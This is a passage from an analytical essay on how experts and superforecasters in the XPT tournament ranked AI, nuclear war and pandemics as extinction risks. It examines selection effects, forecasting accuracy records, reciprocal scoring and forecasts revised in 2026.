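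A better experiment would randomly assign people to spend several weeks studying AI, nuclear war or pandemics, then ask everyone to rank all three risks. If each group ranked its own subject first, the ranking would reflect what people had studied. If all the groups ranked AI first, studying AI could not be the reason. The organisers would have to include the best arguments on both sides, and sceptical readings may be harder to find for AI.

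### What the superforecasters can and cannot rule out

Without such an experiment, the closest thing to a test is the ranking by superforecasters, who have few ties to the community. They still rank AI first as an extinction risk, which we wouldn't expect if community members were responsible for its position.

The 9% who had attended a meetup, about eight of the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI question, are too few to explain that result. If all eight gave high figures for AI, removing them would shift the median down by about four places in the sorted list. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for this median, which corresponds to moving about nine places in either direction. The AI median would therefore probably stay above 0.10%, and so above the nuclear median of 0.074%. For the order to change, removing the same eight people would also have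 to raise the nuclear median.

Effective altruists usually rank engineered pandemics above nuclear war, as Ord does. The superforecasters ranked nuclear war higher, so they didn't simply adopt the community's ranking. Their median AI estimate also fell during the tournament, despite months of contact with the experts.

Superforecasters outside the community may still have picked up its ideas by reading Ord's book or the earlier estimates in the tournament's background material. The superforecasters had also volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, and others with equally good records may have thought the subject too silly to spend months on. So the result makes it unlikely that AI ranks first for extinction only because community members filled the panel, but it can't show that the superforecasters reached their view independently.

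When the question is about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters no longer rank AI first, but the experts, who have more community ties, still do. Selection could explain this difference. The experts might also know more about AI, or the superforecasters might know more about how seldom new dangers turn out as badly as people fear. The two groups differ in training, forecasting experience and community ties, so comparing them isn't enough to separate the effects.

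### How the mix of people changes a majority

Simple arithmetic shows how much a panel's membership could matter. Suppose 90% of community members rank AI first, compared with 30% of everyone else. If members make up a share s of the sample, the share of the whole sample that ranks AI first is

0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.6s.

This is more than half only when s is more than one third. The 90% and 30% are invented, but the table applies them to the real shares of XPT participants who had attended a meetup.

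| Community members in the sample | Share ranking AI first |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 9%, as among the XPT superforecasters | 35% |
| One third | 50% |
| 42%, as among the XPT experts | 55% |
| All | 90% |

Most people in a panel with the experts' mix would rank AI first, while most in a panel with the superforecasters' mix would not, even if no individual changed their views. AI could still be the most common first choice at 35% if the other 65% split fairly evenly among nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

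Researchers can correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting each group by its share of the population they care about. If community members are 1% of that population, the corrected figure is 30.6%, whatever their share of the sample. This works only if the non-members in the sample resemble non-members elsewhere, and they may not, because they agreed to spend months forecasting human extinction.

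The share of members needed for a majority to rank AI first depends heavily on how many non-members do. Let s be the share of estimators who are members, a the share of members who rank AI first, and b the share of non-members who do. If b is below one half, AI has a majority when s is greater than (0.5 − b) ÷ (a − b). With a at 90%, this threshold is one half if b is 10% and one ninth if b is 45%. If more than half of non-members also rank AI first, AI has a majority whatever the share of members.

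The XPT may be in that last position for extinction, at least when the choice is only between AI and nuclear war. Roughly 42 of its 169 participants, or 25%, had attended a meetup. The curves fitted to the forecasts in the previous section suggest that between 65% and 80% of participants rated AI above nuclear war. Even if the lower figure is right and every meetup attendee rated AI higher, the share among everyone else would still be (65 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 53%. This is a narrow majority based on a rough estimate, but the assumptions were deliberately unfavourable to AI. A count of the individual forecasts, split by meetup attendance, would show whether most of the other participants did rate AI higher.

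### Specialists in other dangers and AI developers

The same sorting could happen in other fields and push AI down the ranking. People who fear nuclear war are more likely to go into arms control, and people who fear pandemics are more likely to go into health security. If so, nuclear and biology specialists should each rank their own subject at the top.

The XPT has some evidence on this, and it favours ranking AI first. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's nuclear and biology specialists, combined, gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. That is higher than the 0.55% the nuclear specialists gave for nuclear war and the 1% the biology specialists gave for engineered pathogens, and close to the AI specialists' own 3%. The nuclear and biology specialists may have differed from each other on AI, so the combined figure doesn't prove that both groups ranked it first.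 But the figure is hard to explain if everyone overrates only their own subject.

However, selection for interest in existential risk may have outweighed loyalty to a field. Of the biology group's 14 members, six worked on health security, two worked on technology policy, and only one was a synthetic biologist, so the group was not typical of biologists. Nuclear strategists and virologists with no interest in human extinction might rank AI much lower.

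Climate specialists are a clearer example of people who don't exaggerate their own subject. In pilot interviews, they told the XPT's organisers that they would give climate change an extremely low probability of causing extinction. The organisers also heard that its effects would be too slow to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, so they left climate change out of both sets of questions.

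AI developers have commercial interests that could bias their estimates in either direction. A company may play down the danger to avoid strict regulation, or play it up to make its product seem powerful. In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Industry researchers were less likely to respond, but giving their answers more weight would leave the median about the same. This correction only works if the industry researchers who didn't respond hold similar views to those who did. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, but they made up only 16% of a small sample, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

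Apart from any financial interest, AI researchers may be too relaxed about the risk because anyone who put the chance of extinction at 50% would have had a strong reason to leave the profession or never join it. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% said that misunderstandings of AI research were largely or almost entirely responsible. They may be right, since they know the technology better than most, but this selection could still make the researchers' 5% too low. Selection could also make the safety leaders' 25%, for all causes combined, too high, since people who think the risk is large may be more likely to work on reducing it.

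## What forecasting records say about whom to believe

One way to avoid the selection problem is to judge forecasters by how often they have been right, regardless of who they are. If those with the best records mostly put AI first, or mostly put it behind nuclear war, we would have a reason to follow them where panels disagree. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers, enough for a first attempt at this comparison.

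### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

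The overall tie hides differences between subjects. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off:

| AI result | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
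| Gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the results are independent.

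Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field.

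Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a good score partly reflects an expectation that the world will stay much as it is. That expectation is sensible over most three-year periods, but much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it will keep being right.

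### A correlation near zero

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These scores therefore provide no evidence that the best forecasters in the XPT were either more or less worried about AI than the others.

The sample was large enough to rule out a strong relationship. With all 169 participants, an observed correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so a correlation of 0.5 would have been hard to miss. A moderate link between real skill and risk estimates could still be there, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Luck weakens a correlation according to the formula

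observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill).

If skill explains a quarter of the variation and luck the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a group this size.

We should also expect a null result whoever is right about 2100, because people who make similar predictions about 2025 will get similar scores. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future. Suppose a worried participant gives some event a 25% chance and a relaxed one gives it 20%. If the event happens, that favours the worried participant by only 1.25 to 1, and it would take about ten independent events like it to reach 10 to 1.

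For the ranking, the ratio between each person's AI and nuclear estimates matters more than either estimate alone. On a logarithmic scale the ratio is a difference, and covariances subtract:

cov(accuracy, log AI − log nuclear) = cov(accuracy, log AI) − cov(accuracy, log nuclear).

If accuracy is unrelated to both estimates, it is also unrelated to their ratio, so keeping only the most accurate participants should leave AI's average lead about the same. But the correlations are only close to zero, and two small correlations with opposite signs could combine into a noticeable one. Correlating accuracy with each person's own ratio would settle this.

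Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of a very different group, 421 people who forecast a year of AI developments. Accuracy again differed little between camps, with those who expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030 about as accurate as those who expected this later. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so the sample had few sceptics about risk to compare with the rest.

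### Predicting what other people will say

The XPT also measured skill by reciprocal scoring, which tests how well participants predict each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did best on this measure gave lower estimates for every kind of risk.

Karger and colleagues recommended the method in their 2022 proposal. The idea is that if someone knows only that the others are careful and well informed, their best strategy is to work out the answer carefully too. But XPT participants knew much more, since they had spent months reading one another's comments. They could score well by remembering what the others believed, whether or not those beliefs were right.

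The measure may also penalise high estimates more than low ones. Suppose the group's median for AI extinction is 0.4%, and each person's guess at that median is the geometric mean of their own estimate and the true median.

| Own estimate | Guess at the group's median | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.6 |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.016% | 0.08% | 0.32 |

The person at 10% and the person at 0.016% both differ from the median by a factor of 25, but the worried person's error is five times as large. If the score depends on percentage points, worried people will score near the bottom, and relaxed people will score near the top along with typical ones. The best scorers will then have a lower median than the whole group, even if they know no more about AI than the others. Karger and colleagues' later finding that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's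 forecasts fits this explanation.

It may not be the whole explanation. Knowing what other informed people think is a skill, and some evidence suggests that people who have it also forecast near-term events well. That would not contradict the null result, because two weak correlations can produce an even weaker one. If reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.3 with both short-run accuracy and low risk estimates, and nothing else connected accuracy with low estimates, those two would have a correlation of only 0.09. Still, a score based on agreement with a group is a poor way to decide whether the group is right.

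### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Three years is a short record for a question about 2100. The longest test is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which revisits forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions.

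The researchers scored forecasts by their squared error, known as the Brier score, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Average Brier score | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The proliferation result is some evidence against the claim that specialists exaggerate their own subject. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders.

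It is hard to say which of these AI risk resembles. Proliferation specialists can study reactors, enrichment plants and past weapons programmes, and AI specialists have similarly detailed knowledge of how current systems improve. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a system more capable than people would behave, so any advantage AI specialists have may be limited to forecasting progress.

The study is also small and rough. Only four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They say the main value of the work is to start a conversation about better studies.

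The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a much smaller event than the nuclear catastrophes in the XPT:

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. But their long-range forecasts were almost the same as everyone else's, so that record doesn't help in choosing between the groups' views of 2097. The XPT has the opposite problem, because its forecasters disagreed widely about the distant future but little about the near future.

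A good record can also depend on a disaster not having happened yet. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year forecasts would then have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Any surprise disaster that the top forecasters had dismissed more firmly than other people would reverse the ranking in the same way.

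They recommend logarithmic scoring for such events because Brier scores barely differ between small probabilities. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties, −ln(0.01) and −ln(0.001), are 4.6 and 6.9. The superforecasters and AI specialists in the XPT differed over probabilities of about this size.

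### What forecasters changed in 2026

By 2026 the superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a repeated question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap in nine months.

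The superforecasters now expect advanced AI slightly sooner than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. Together, the superforecasters' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, the XPT superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI would meet a more demanding definition by 2070. The difference in definitions explains part of the change, but probably not all of it.

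Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and again found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. People have revised their timelines in both directions. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, which collects individuals' published dates for human-level AI, only one person moved their date earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 did so.

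Researchers have re-asked only some of the risk questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a global catastrophe, using the XPT's threshold, and told them to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI was still only a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

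| Experts' medians | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

The institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent before taking the median, which reflects individuals' rankings better than a ratio of two medians would. The typical expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI if progress is rapid, so AI ranks first. That share falls to about 30% if progress is slow, leaving enough risk among the other causes that nuclear war could rank above AI. AI's share may be large partly because of how risks are classified, since some respondents argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe.

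The survey asked about AI and about all causes together, but not separately about nuclear war or pandemics, and it used a different panel from the XPT's. Nobody appears to have asked the original participants the extinction questions again. The institute now collects weekly risk forecasts from AI models, as described in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to learn how AI performance declines on less ordinary ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists similar reservations from superforecasters about this leading test of AI forecasting. Many of its questions concern weather, sport and financial data, and skill at these is no better a guide to how well a model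 can forecast extinction than to how well a person can.

### Why misjudging progress is not the same as misjudging danger

A risk estimate combines two judgements, as Ord's did: the chance that very capable AI arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does. People who underestimated AI progress therefore didn't necessarily underestimate the risk. The two invented forecasters below both underestimated progress and then corrected the mistake.

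| | Chance that capable AI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, before | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Worried, after | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Relaxed, before | 10% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Relaxed, after | 90% | 0.3% | 0.27% |

The correction raises both estimates ninefold, so they still differ by a factor of 100. A similar pattern appeared in the institute's 2023 follow-up study. Sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same chance of AI outperforming people at most mental work by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170.

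The chance of catastrophe could change as AI improves. Respondents to the 2026 survey argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which would raise the chance. If very capable systems arrive and cause little harm, that would be some reason to lower the estimate. People who forecast AI's capabilities well may still predict its consequences badly. The median forecast in Epoch AI's survey was almost exactly right about scores on two difficult AI tests, but it had three leading AI companies reaching $16 billion in annualised revenue, and they reached $30.4 billion. It also had 2% of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true figure.

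The correction can still change the ranking because it barely changes the nuclear estimate. The XPT superforecasters rated nuclear war twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, so a ninefold increase in the AI estimate would put AI ahead, though it would not overturn a lead of 100 to 1.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. But people who agree on whether such AI has arrived can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.
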